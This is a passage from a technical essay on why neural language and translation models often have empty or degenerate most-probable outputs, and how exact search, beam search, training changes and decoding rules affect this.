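One Chinese headline reported that a bomb in a tourist area of Thailand had killed four people. The model's most probable translation was the empty text, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable translation of exactly four tokens was "Four people died", at −9.22, and the most probable of exactly 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The empty text was only about five times as probable as the 12-token translation, which is a good one.

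The story model gave similar results. In a random selection of its fixed-length modes, every one was grammatical and fitted the story.

Yoshida and colleagues describe the fixed-length modes as nearly always fluent and relevant when the length is sufficient, though their list of translations includes some failures. For a sentence about Tata Steel with a 30-token reference, the most probable ten-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title unrelated to steel. Another sentence, a short one, already had a good translation, but setting the length to 12 added a hash sign at each end. The average score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is in meaning to the reference, rose from 27.7 at six tokens to 47.9 at 12. The trend is encouraging, but it covers only lengths much shorter than an ordinary paragraph.

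### Why long answers lose to the empty text

Like Stahlberg and Byrne, Yoshida and colleagues found that longer inputs more often had empty modes in translation. This happened even though the probability of the empty translation fell as the source grew longer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also reports that empty modes became more common in the LLaMA family as reference answers got longer, even though the probability of an empty answer fell or barely changed.

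This happens because the best full answer loses probability much faster than the empty text. Its probability falls exponentially with length, while the empty text needs only one end token however long the input is.

The published log-probabilities allow a rough calculation. For ten short inputs to the translation model, picked at random, the modes were all real translations. They had an average log-probability of −4.6, and the references averaged 12 tokens, which works out at about −0.38 per token. For longer inputs with an empty mode, the empty text had a log-probability of around −7.7. Suppose that the empty text starts at −7 and loses a further 0.03 per token of reference length. The 0.03 is an assumption, chosen to represent a slow decline. For a reference of $n$ tokens, the two are equally probable when

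$$-0.38\,n = -7 - 0.03\,n, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{7}{0.35} = 20$$

| Reference length | Log-probability of best full answer | Log-probability of empty text | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −3.8 | −7.3 | Full answer, 33 times as probable |
| 20 tokens | −7.6 | −7.6 | Tie |
| 30 tokens | −11.4 | −7.9 | Empty text, 33 times as probable |
| 40 tokens | −15.2 | −8.2 | Empty text, 1,100 times as probable |

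Real sentences scatter widely around these lines, so some short inputs have empty modes and some long ones don't, but the switch is still abrupt. Meanwhile, blank samples become rarer with length, from about 1 in 1,500 at 10 tokens to 1 in 3,600 at 40, so someone who judged the model by its samples would conclude that the problem was getting better.

Making the empty text 100 times less probable lowers its log-probability by 4.6. This only moves the crossing point, the length beyond which the empty text is more probable than the answer, from 20 tokens to 33. At the same rate per token, a 500-token answer would be more probable than the empty text only if the empty text's probability were below about 3 × 10⁻⁸³.

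### Tasks where the mode is a good answer

If this account is right, a model should have sensible modes whenever its best answer is very probable, even if the model sometimes stops too early. Word inflection is a good test because there is nearly always just one correct answer. The model receives a word and a grammatical description, such as the German *Bruder* ("brother") and "genitive plural", and spells out the right form, *Brüder*, one character at a time.

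In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on morphological inflection in 90 languages. Under their Transformer, the mode was never the empty string. Greedy decoding missed the mode less than 1% of the time, and a beam of 10 always found it.

The empty text had an average log-probability of −6.56 here, or about 1 in 700, which makes it more than ten times as probable as an empty answer from LLaMA. It was still not the most probable output, because the best inflection had an average log-probability of −0.62, a probability of about 0.54.

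Forster and colleagues also tested a neural version of the hidden Markov model, which did have empty modes, 2.03% of the time on average. Nearly all of them came from languages with little training data. The worst case was Zarma, a West African language with only 56 training examples, where the mode was empty 81.25% of the time. So a shortage of data can produce empty modes even when there is only one right answer.

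Inflected words are both short and unambiguous, so either property could explain why inflection models avoid this problem. Grammar correction helps to separate the two, because its outputs are whole sentences but each sentence can be corrected in a limited number of ways. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained models for grammar correction and translation using the same basic network. In grammar correction, the single most probable output had 40% of the probability on average, the modes weren't too short, and beam search made no search errors once the beam was wider than 10. In translation, the 1,000 most probable texts that beam search found rarely had even half the probability between them. With a beam of 500, it still missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair.

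Length therefore matters mainly because longer answers usually leave more room for choice. Stahlberg and colleagues also compared sentences within each task, measuring ambiguity by how much different people's reference answers varied. More ambiguous sentences needed a longer search and produced more search errors, but the correlations were only about 0.2, so this measure explains only a small part of the variation between sentences.

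### Current models

The largest models with published exact modes appear to be LLaMA-7B and two models derived from it, all from 2023. No exact results seem to have been published for models released in 2025 or 2026, and nothing firm is known about the modes of current assistants.

Recent work uses approximations instead of exact search. *Reflection-Window Decoding* (2025) calls the most probable text intractable to find for any modern model, even at fewer than 100 tokens, and uses beam search as a stand-in. That is fair as a general warning, but exact search succeeded on LLaMA-7B, even with some branches running to hundreds of tokens, because the modes were probable enough for pruning to work. Zenn and Geiping studied Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to about 8 billion parameters, using beam search with a width of at most three and the best of at most 32 samples.

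Approximations this narrow would almost certainly miss an empty mode. If a model gives the empty answer a probability of 1 in 9,000, as LLaMA typically did, fewer than 0.4% of 32-sample batches will contain an empty answer. A beam of three can keep the empty answer only if the end token is among the three most probable first tokens, and the beam search that Zenn and Geiping used also normalises for length.

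The crossing-point calculation suggests how improbable short replies must be for a current assistant's most probable output on a long task to be sensible. Suppose the assistant assigns a high probability, 0.9, to every token of a 500-token answer. The whole answer then has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so it can be the most probable output only if the empty reply and every other short reply are each less probable than that.

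## Whether the model, the data or the decision rule is at fault

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, trained a German-English translation model on 4.5 million sentence pairs after removing every pair with an empty side, so the model had never seen an empty translation. They then ran a very wide beam search on 200 test sentences. For 52.5% of them, the most probable output the search found was empty.

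Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the model for giving the empty text too much probability. Others blame the data, since a little repetitive noise can give even a perfect model a bad mode. Others think it is a mistake to look for the mode at all.

Part of the disagreement arises because "model error" has two meanings. In the strict sense, a model makes an error when its probabilities differ from those of the data. Yan and colleagues also call it an error when a model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The toy model has no errors in the strict sense, though it ranks a blank above every full text.

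### An end token in the wrong place

The German-English model gave the empty translation an average log-probability of −9.41, or about 1 in 12,000. At that rate, the training data would have contained around 370 empty translations. It contained none, so this model does have an error in the strict sense.

Shi and colleagues trace the problem to the end token. A translation model scores each possible next token by combining a vector that summarises the source and the text so far with a fixed vector for that token. Every training sentence ends with the same end token, whatever its length. Training has to raise that token's score where sentences end and lower it everywhere else, but it does this imperfectly, so the model gives some probability to lengths that never occur in the data, including zero. At the first position, the end token was almost 4,000 times as probable as the least likely word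 in the vocabulary.

To test this, they gave the model 512 end tokens, one for each length, and let a translation end only with the token that matched its length. The log-probability of the empty translation dropped from −9.41 to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They had also exempted the new end tokens from label smoothing, but that probably didn't cause the drop, since a model trained without smoothing still gave the empty translation a log-probability of −8.94.

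Separate end tokens only partly fixed the lengths, raising the total output length from 26% to 74% of the total reference length.

At its usual setting, label smoothing shifts a tenth of the target probability from the correct token to the others. In the German-English model, this lowered the empty text's log-probability slightly, from −8.94 to −9.41, but lowered the correct translation's by more. The correct translation's average log-probability per token fell from −0.40 to −0.51, so a 20-token reference went from −8.0, which is more probable than the empty text, to −10.2, which is less probable. The length at which the empty text overtakes the reference fell from about 22 tokens to 18.

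Several of these studies changed one aspect of training and recounted the empty outputs. Yan and colleagues used exact search, while Shi and colleagues used beam search with a width of 512, which can miss the empty output even when it is the most probable one.

| Change to training | Language pair | Empty before | Empty after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate end token for each length | German-English | 52.5% | 2.5% | Shi and colleagues |
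| No label smoothing | German-English | 52.5% | 43.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| No label smoothing | Chinese-English | 41.1% | 14.6% | Yan and colleagues |
| No label smoothing | English-French | 46.8% | 19.5% | Yan and colleagues |
| Machine translations added to the data | English-French | 46.8% | 27.3% | Yan and colleagues |
| Only the commonest half of target lengths kept | English-German | 42.5% | 1.0% | Shi and colleagues |

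The last row is the hardest to interpret. For each source length, Shi and colleagues kept only the training pairs whose translations had one of the more common lengths. This cut the effective number of equally likely target lengths from 27.4 to 6.9. Empty outputs almost vanished, even though the training data had contained no empty translations to remove. That fits the end-token explanation, because a model trained on fewer different lengths should spread less probability to unseen ones. But the filter would also have removed truncated and mismatched translations, so noisy data could also explain the result.

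Another approach is to let the model rule texts out completely. The usual output function, softmax, gives every token some probability. Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced it with a family of functions called entmax, which can give a token exactly zero. The version of entmax they used for translation computes

$$p_i = \max\left(0, \tfrac{z_i}{2} - c\right)^2$$

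where $z_i$ is the score and $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example with scores of 3, 2 and 0, $c$ is 0.589 and the probabilities change from 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 to 0.831, 0.169 and 0.

Translation models trained this way rarely gave the empty text any probability. Peters and Martins also report that label smoothing improves calibration but makes empty modes more common with either output function.

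A model should give empty texts zero probability only if they never occur. The toy model's data includes some, so a model that gave them zero probability would be a worse predictor, with infinite log-loss on that data, even though its mode would be better.

### Predicting one token at a time

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute the fault to label bias, which arises from the way models build sentences. A model that normalises its probabilities at every step has to divide all of a partial text's probability among its continuations. If it has overestimated the partial text, later steps can't reduce their total probability.

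Their example is a system that translates *un hélicoptère* word by word, so it must choose the article before the noun. Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. If "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" split the 0.6 equally, they get 0.2 each, while "autogyro" gets the whole 0.4. The most probable translation is then "an autogyro".

A text that ends early is an extreme case, because only one continuation is possible after the end token. Murray and Chiang describe the probability that the model gives to ending immediately as a budget for the full translation. For one sentence, about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing, the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1. A full translation needed a higher total to win, but the correct one had fallen below −10.1 by the third step. To avoid this, the model would have had to predict at the first position how improbable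 the whole translation would be, and make the end token even less probable.

The training loss puts little pressure on a model to do this, according to Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*. Take a correct text $y^+$ with $\ell$ tokens and an incorrect text $y^-$ with just one. Define

$$m_L = \log p(y^+_1) - \log p(y^-_1), \qquad m_R = \sum_{j=2}^{\ell} \log p(y^+_j \mid y^+_{<j})$$

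The correct text outranks the incorrect one only if $m_L + m_R$ is positive. If there are two possible first tokens, the loss on the correct text is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m_L}\right) - m_R$$

The first term shrinks quickly, from 0.0067 at $m_L = 5$ to 0.00005 at $m_L = 10$, so raising $m_L$ further gains almost nothing. But $m_R$ is always negative, and becomes more negative as the text gets longer. For a 30-token text at −0.4 per token, it is about −12, which an $m_L$ of 10 doesn't offset.

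They checked this on artificial data in which the correct long sequence always had a probability of 0.54 and the incorrect short one 0.4, whatever the length, so the mode of the data was correct. They trained a next-token model on 10,000 samples, along with a model that scores whole sequences and normalises once. With no penalty on large parameters, both learned the same margin between the two sequences. As the penalty grew, the next-token model's margin shrank and then turned negative, so it ranked the short sequence first. At a moderate penalty, this happened whenever the correct sequence was longer than two tokens.

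Sountsov and Sarawagi looked at the wrong answers that beam search returned from chat models trained on Reddit comments and film subtitles. In 27% of the Reddit cases and 21% of the subtitle cases, the model assigned the correct token a higher probability where the correct and wrong answers first differed, but assigned the whole correct answer a lower probability.

Predicting one token at a time doesn't produce bad modes by itself, though it seems to make a model more vulnerable to imperfect training. The chain rule is exact, so a next-token model that sees the whole input can represent any distribution over texts. Sountsov and Sarawagi accept this and say that with unlimited data and capacity the model would be right at every length. They also argue that label bias in its original sense requires a model that can't yet see part of its input, as in the helicopter example, whereas a translation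 model sees the whole source sentence before it starts. In their artificial experiment, the error appeared only with the penalty on parameters.

A margin can be negative even when training was perfect. The toy model matches its data exactly, but if a full text counts as correct and the blank as incorrect, $m_L$ is 8.5, $m_R$ is −68.6 and the total is −60.1.

The same caution applies to Murray and Chiang's remedy, which adds a fixed reward $\gamma$ to a text's log-probability for every word. They learn $\gamma$ by translating some sentences, raising it when the outputs are too short and lowering it when they are too long. In a Russian-English system with a beam of 1,000, 37.3% of outputs were empty and the total length was 31% of the references'. With a reward of 0.56 per word, the length rose to 102%. They see the reward as a repair to a faulty model, but a reward of just over 0.60 per token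 would also lift the toy model's full texts above its blank, and the toy model has no fault. We therefore can't infer where the problem came from just because the reward fixes it.

### How little noise it takes

The claim by Yoshida and colleagues that even a perfect model could have bad modes needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose there are $M$ equally good texts, and that with probability $\varepsilon$ the data contain one of $K$ equally likely bad texts instead. Each good text then has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/M$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/K$. A bad text is the mode when

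$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{M}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon > \frac{K}{K+M}$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad texts, the threshold is 10/30, so the mode would still be a good translation even if almost one-third of the data were noise. If the abstract of a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ good versions and the same 10 bad texts, the threshold is about $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one abstract in a trillion were noise, the most probable abstract would be a bad text, even though sampling would produce a bad text only about once in a trillion draws.

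They call such bad texts low-entropy distractors. A distractor can be rare, as long as it comes in so few versions that each is more probable than any one good text. The toy model's blank has only one version, so it meets this condition if its probability is above $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$, and blanks are about $10^{26}$ times more common than that.

Good texts are never all equally probable in practice, but this changes little. Let $g$ be the most probable good text's share of the total probability of good texts, and let $b$ be the most probable bad text's share of the total probability of bad texts. The threshold becomes $g/(g+b)$. It falls as $g$ falls, and $g$ is smaller for longer texts, so they tolerate less noise.

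In translation, a copy of the input can become the mode even when copies are rare in the training data, because each sentence has only one exact copy. If 1% of the training pairs are copies, the copy becomes the mode once there are more than 99 equally good translations. Ott and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding copied sentences to the training data. Eikema and Aziz (2020) recount in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the model then gave copies too much probability, and that copying became more frequent as the beam got wider. Yoshida and colleagues add that degenerate outputs in those experiments were more common when the model was more uncertain, as the threshold would lead us to expect.

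Correcting for length can't solve the whole problem. A copy of the source is about as long as a good translation, so dividing by length doesn't remove its advantage. Even if only one translation in a billion were a copy, the copy would have a log-probability of −20.7. A model whose translations average a log-probability of −0.38 per token would give the copy a higher probability than any translation longer than about 55 tokens.

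One objection to blaming noisy data is that Shi and colleagues had removed all the empty translations from theirs and still got empty outputs. *Making the Most of your Model* accepts that any probability their model gives the empty text is therefore an error, but describes it as a mistaken generalisation from data that originally contained such texts. It gives the example of a bet that risks $1,000 to win $1 if the test set has no empty outputs. Few people would take that bet, so they must also give an empty output some probability.

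Someone who turns down the bet must think there is at least about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an empty output somewhere in the test set. For 3,000 sentences, that is about 1 in 3 million per sentence. The German-English model gave the empty text about 250 times that probability. But even 1 in 3 million is a log-probability of −14.9, which is higher than the −15.3 of a 30-token reference averaging −0.51 per token. A model with no more than a sensible doubt about its data could therefore have the empty text as its mode for a long sentence.

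Removing empty texts also leaves other truncated ones. According to the same work, even when a model has correctly learned to rule out the empty translation, its most probable output may still be one word followed by the end token.

Yan and colleagues filtered an English-German training set to remove sentences in the wrong language and pairs that didn't match, then measured the ten most probable translations on a scale where 0 means average quality. Filtering improved the score from −60 to −45, and with a newer collection of 37 million pairs, filtered in the same way, the score reached −22. But the order of the ten translations was still no better than random, so the kind of noise these filters catch can't be the whole explanation.

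### Noise that harms samples and spares the mode

Some noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which every word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A plain sample from a perfect model would contain ten misspellings on average, but the mode would contain none, because the correct spelling of each word is at least nine times as probable as any particular misspelling.

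(They put the chance of a sample without errors at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that every word is wrong. The chance of no errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. This is still rare enough for their argument.)

Misspellings are common, so they often appear in samples, but they rarely appear in the mode because there are many different ones and each is improbable. A blank page or a copied prompt rarely appears in samples, but it can become the mode because it is the same output every time and its probability isn't split among variants. Top-p sampling and low temperature suppress misspellings because these are usually improbable tokens in their context.

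### Whether to look for the mode at all

Eikema and Aziz argue for judging what a model has learned by its plain samples rather than its mode. The mode is a single outcome, often with very little probability, so it can be empty even when the model predicts the right average length.

They trained models without label smoothing to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. On sentences held out from the training data, they compared plain samples and beam search outputs with human references. The samples were about as long as the references, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. They also compared all three with the training data on words, pairs of adjacent words and word order. References usually matched the training data best, followed by samples, and beam search outputs matched worst on nearly every measure.

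The probability was also spread thinly. They drew 1,000 samples for each held-out sentence and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. The average total was between 16.4% and 57.8%, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, it was between 6.9% and 9.1% for English and German and below 1% for the other pairs, though the Sinhala and Nepali test sets came from another domain. For 37% of the held-out sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different.

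Between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples. If every sentence had the same chance of producing one, the rate would be one in 13,000 samples at the low end and one in 2,900 at the high end. The lower rate is close to that of Shi and colleagues' German-English model.

This comparison doesn't completely rule out a fault in the model. One empty translation in 12,000 barely changes the average length or the word counts, so a model can match all of these statistics and still give empty texts far more probability than the data support. Shi and colleagues found this kind of error. The two results are compatible, because Eikema and Aziz measured the model's usual output, in which empty translations are very rare.

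Low probability alone also doesn't make the mode a bad choice, as the coin example showed. Eikema and Aziz note that choosing the mode is the best policy if an output earns one point for matching the reference exactly and nothing otherwise. In the toy model, always answering with the blank text will match the next document once in 10,000 tries, far more often than any other answer, so the blank is the right choice under that scoring. The better argument against the mode is that readers don't judge translations this way, since a translation can be excellent without matching anyone else's word for word.

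Single samples scored far below beam search on the English-German test set, with 20.5 against 34.9 on METEOR, an automatic measure of translation quality. Using the reference translation to pick the best of 30 samples for each sentence would raise the score to 35.7. So the model does produce good translations, but none of them stands out by its probability. Eikema and Aziz therefore recommend choosing the sample that is most similar to the others on average, which is called minimum Bayes risk decoding.

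Yoshida and colleagues draw a different conclusion. They would keep searching for the most probable text but limit the search to texts with some desired property, such as a certain length:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; p(y \mid x, A(y) = a)$$

Here $A(y)$ is the property and $a$ is the value it should have. Their exact searches at fixed lengths are one case, with length as the property. For longer outputs, they used a classifier to guide beam search towards texts with the right property. The resulting texts were more probable than those from ordinary beam search, and human raters judged them better. This is evidence against abandoning the search for probable texts altogether, although the method requires knowing in advance which properties to ask for.

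### Where good modes get lost

Nobody knows the true distribution of real language, so it is hard to tell whether the data or the model lost a good mode. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho, 2021) avoided this problem by using small invented languages. Each had a vocabulary of seven tokens and a maximum sequence length of ten, which gives about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to list.

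They made three kinds of language. In the first, a randomly initialised neural network assigned the probabilities, so the tokens in a sequence depended on each other. In the second, each sequence got its own random probability, with no pattern. The third combined the two, to imitate a real language that follows rules but has exceptions. They trained a recurrent network on samples from each language, then generated sequences from the trained network with beam search and plain sampling.

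They defined a mode recovery cost to measure how well a later stage preserves the top sequences. The cost is the number of sequences one must go through on the model's own list, starting from the most probable, to find all of the $k$ most probable sequences in the true language. If $k$ is 200, a perfect model would have a cost of 200, and a model that ranks the last of the 200 in 5,000th place would have a cost of 5,000.

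Some of the loss occurred before training, because the most common sequences in a sample of half a million from the mixed language were already a poor guide to that language's most probable ones. Training made this much worse for the mixed language. It made almost no difference for the patternless language, because the network memorised its data. For the rule-based language, the trained model was sometimes a better guide than its training data, probably because the language and the model were both networks of the same type and favoured short sequences.

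No one had added noise to these languages and the correct answer was known, so the extra loss in training is an error of the model. A mixture of rules and exceptions is enough to cause it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice, because Kulikov and colleagues assigned the exceptions at random, whereas exceptions in real text usually have some relation to meaning. Ten tokens is also shorter than most sentences.

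The loss at the data stage is probably worse for real text. In a million documents from the toy model's data, the blank would almost certainly be the only text to appear more than once, so you couldn't tell which full text is most probable by counting documents. Web pages have the same problem, since the texts that recur word for word are often error messages and boilerplate. A model can learn the probability of these repeated bad texts directly, but it has to infer the probability of every good long text from its parts.

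### What a perfect model would change

A good model can have a bad mode, as the toy model does, but a bad mode can also come from a flaw in the model. The German-English model's empty translations came largely from a fault in how it learned to use the end token, and correcting that fault removed nearly all of them. For outputs of about a sentence, better training can make a large difference to the mode.

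For long texts, a perfect model would probably still have a bad mode. Each extra bit of variety among the good texts halves the amount of noise the data can contain before the mode becomes a bad text, and at 100 bits no real cleaning process could remove enough noise. A perfect model would reproduce whatever noise remained. It would also lack the training errors that might happen to push a repeated bad text below its true probability.

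Some of the claims conflict. Peters and Martins think a model should score good translations above bad ones, and Sountsov and Sarawagi want the margin between a correct text and a short incorrect one to be positive. Calibration guarantees neither, because it requires the model's probabilities to match the frequencies in the data. A model could be trained for a different goal, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the length problem disappeared when models were trained directly for a high BLEU score. However, the scores of a model trained this way may no longer match how often texts occur.

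On this view, the complaints about the training loss and the decision rule are closely related. Log-loss rewards a model for matching frequencies, but searching for the mode treats those frequencies as a ranking of quality. Sountsov and Sarawagi would change the training, while Eikema and Aziz would change the decoder, and either change could remove the mismatch.

Researchers still disagree about what the most probable output would be like if the distractors were excluded. Eikema and Aziz call the mode of a translation model essentially arbitrary, because it has so little probability. Yoshida and colleagues expect a search that excludes the distractors to find a good text. The results of the fixed-length searches support Yoshida and colleagues, but only for short texts. Nobody has been able to run the search that would settle the question for texts of several hundred tokens.

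## Beam search and why its errors protect it

Beam search ranks texts by log-probability, as exact search does, but it keeps only a fixed number of partial texts, so it often misses the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne found that in most of these cases the most probable text was an empty translation. Beam search avoids the empty translation because of when it compares texts.

### What beam search compares and what it drops

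With a width of 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each step of beam search produces 320,000 extended texts and permanently discards all but the ten with the highest log-probability so far. The search does not estimate how much log-probability each text will lose later.

*If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister, Cotterell and Vieira, 2020) defines a version of beam search in which a finished text stays in the ranking with a fixed score. Unfinished texts keep losing log-probability as they grow, so a finished text moves up the ranking if it stays in the beam long enough. A very short text usually drops out before then because, when it ends, the competing texts are just as short and most of their losses are still to come.

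In Murray and Chiang's Olympic rowing sentence, the empty translation has a probability of about 1 in 24,000, and the correct translation falls below that by its third token. But a beam of width 10 has already dropped the empty translation at the first token if ten other first tokens are each more probable.

### Beam search on the toy model

The toy model has 8,192 partial texts of 13 tokens, all more probable than the blank. After 14 tokens, every partial text is less probable than the blank, so the blank ranks first if it is still in the beam.

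| Beam width | Step at which the blank drops out | Output | Log-probability of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Full text | −69.3 |
| 10 | 4 | Full text | −69.3 |
| 100 | 7 | Full text | −69.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Full text | −69.3 |
| 8,192 | 13 | Full text | −69.3 |
| 8,193 | Never | Blank | −9.2 |

Raising the beam width from 1 to 8,192 gains nothing. Raising it to 8,193 increases the output's log-probability by 60 and makes the output useless. Someone who tested widths up to 8,000 would see no sign of the problem.

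The same limit that makes exact search feasible applies here. If the mode has probability $\gamma$, at most $1/\gamma$ texts can have probability $\gamma$ or more at any step, so a beam of width $1/\gamma$ is guaranteed to find the mode. For the toy model, this width is 10,000, although 8,193 is enough.

These figures depend on how the program treats finished texts. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) points out that widely used software, including fairseq and Hugging Face's Transformers, stops once it has found $K$ finished texts, returns the best of them and discards the unfinished ones. If such a program also moves finished texts to a separate list, where they don't compete for places, the blank has to rank among the best $K$ only once, at the first step. The toy model has three possible first tokens, so a width of 3 would be enough to return the blank.

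### Why real models need less width

The toy model is unusually hard for beam search because its choices are all evenly balanced, which leaves thousands of partial texts equally probable. Real models put most of the probability on one token at some positions and spread it over many tokens at others.

Like the toy model, a variant writes a blank with probability 0.0001 and otherwise writes 100 tokens, but at every step one favourite token has a probability of 0.9 and 1,000 alternatives share the other 0.1 equally. The variant is less predictable, with an entropy of 1.47 bits per token instead of 1, yet a beam of width 2 finds the blank. Any text containing an alternative has a probability below 0.0001, so the only partial text that ranks above the blank is the run of favourites, which falls below it at the 88th token.

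The beam width needed to find the empty output therefore depends more on how many good alternatives the model has at each step than on how uncertain it is. A choice between two equally good words doubles the number of high-probability candidates competing with the empty output, while a long tail of unlikely words adds none.

Translation models seem to lie between these two cases. In the German-English model that Shi and colleagues studied, the empty translation had an average probability of about 1 in 12,000, so a beam would need a width of around 12,000 to be guaranteed to find it. But a width of 512 returned it for more than half of the sentences. Ott and colleagues also report, in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, that even fairly narrow beams find very probable translations.

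*Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares a beam of width 5 with an exact search that had to produce at least a quarter as many tokens as the source. It estimates that, with the shortest outputs ruled out, the beam found the most probable translation for about 70% of sentences. This is probably a little generous, because it counts sentences on which both methods had the same BLEU score, even if the translations differed, and because the exact search had finished only 77–79% of the test set after nearly 100 days, presumably the easiest sentences.

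### The beam search curse

Older translation systems, which pieced sentences together from a table of phrases, used beam widths of 100 to 500, and a wider beam usually gave a better translation. But when Koehn and Knowles varied the beam width of neural systems for eight language pairs in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), quality rose to a peak and then fell in almost all of them. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech-English to about 30 for English-Romanian. Quality fell mainly because wider beams gave shorter translations.

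*Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also found that very large beams did worse than a well-tuned one, which gained more than one BLEU point. Researchers came to call this fall in quality the beam search curse.

Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) explain in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* why wider beams produce shorter outputs. A wider beam explores more partial texts, so it comes across an end token earlier. It also collects more finished texts of different lengths, and the search tends to pick a shorter one because shorter texts tend to have higher log-probabilities. The phrase-based systems also favoured short translations, but they stopped only when they had covered the whole source sentence, so no end token could cut a translation off.

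Some of the measured damage comes from BLEU itself, which multiplies the score of an output that is too short by

$$e^{1 - 1/r}$$

where $r$ is the length of the output divided by that of the reference. In Yang and colleagues' Chinese-English system, a plain beam of width 5 produced translations at 87% of the reference length, which costs 14% of the score. The penalty is not just a quirk of the metric, because a translation that is much too short has left something out, and Murray and Chiang saw the same fall with METEOR.

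Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, extended the finding from translation to summarisation and image captioning. They scored translations and captions with BLEU, and summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a human summary.

| Task | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 25 | Width 100 | Width 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
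| English-German translation | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
| English-French translation | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarisation | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captioning | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

All four peak at a width of 3 or 5. At a width of 250, both translation models and the summariser score lower than they do with greedy decoding, though the summariser is only about one point below its peak.

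Cohen and Beck looked at where a beam's output first departs from the most probable next token, and by how much. They call such a departure a discrepancy and measure it by the difference in log-probability. In one of their examples, the French word *comment* ("how") can be followed by *vas*, with a log-probability of −0.69, *est* (−0.92) or *venu* (−2.99). Choosing *est* is therefore a discrepancy of 0.23, and choosing *venu* is a discrepancy of 2.30.

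With a beam width of 5, the English-German model began 386 translations with a token other than the most probable one. Of these, 200 were better than the greedy translation and 169 were worse. As the width grew, more translations contained such discrepancies early on, and most of the additional ones were in translations that had got worse. These discrepancies also tended to be larger. The typical bad translation started with a very improbable token and continued with tokens to which the model then assigned very high probability.

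A copy of the source sentence starts with an improbable word and continues with very probable ones. If the first copied word has a probability of 0.001 and each later one 0.99, a 20-token copy has a log-probability of −7.1. A good 20-token translation whose log-probability falls by 0.38 with each token ends at −7.6, so the copy is more probable. But the copy only moves ahead at the 19th token. After one token, it is at −6.9 and the translation is at −0.4, so a narrow beam is likely to drop the copy, while a very wide one may keep it to the end. An empty translation is the extreme case, because its only token is a very improbable end-of-sequence token.

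Cohen and Beck tested whether large discrepancies cause the damage by banning them. One rule rejects any token whose log-probability is too far below that of the best token, and another rejects any token that ranks too low. With limits tuned on separate data, both rules removed the fall in quality at large beam widths. Since the model and the beam widths were unchanged, this is good evidence that large discrepancies cause the damage.

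The curse also affects fewer sentences than the averages suggest. He and colleagues compared beam widths of 5 and 100 on 3,004 English-German sentences. The wider beam lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 27.4 overall, but it improved 506 sentences, worsened 530 and left the other 1,968 scores unchanged. When the wider beam raised log-probability only slightly, the translation was about as likely to get better as worse. The larger the gain, the more likely the translation was to get worse, as we would expect if the biggest gains come from short or copied texts.

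Forster and colleagues found that wider beams did not reduce quality in word inflection, where the most probable output is usually right.

### Length normalisation and word rewards

The most common remedy is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its length. In the toy model, with the end token included in the length, the blank scores −9.2 and a full text scores −69.3/101 = −0.69, so beam search returns the full text at any width.

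In Koehn and Knowles's systems, normalisation raised the best score for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for almost all the pairs, but quality still fell at larger widths. In the example above, the copied sentence still scores higher than the translation after normalisation, averaging −0.355 per token against −0.38.

The other common remedy is a word reward like Murray and Chiang's, a fixed bonus per token. It has to suit the beam width, because the width determines which rivals the reward must beat. Suppose the best translation has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −8.0, and the search can also find these three:

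| Candidate | Log-probability | Found by | Reward at which the best translation wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 tokens, slightly shortened | −7.6 | Narrow and wide beams | Above 0.20 |
| 10 tokens, half missing | −5.0 | Wide beams only | Above 0.30 |
| 24 tokens, padded | −9.8 | Narrow and wide beams | Below 0.45 |

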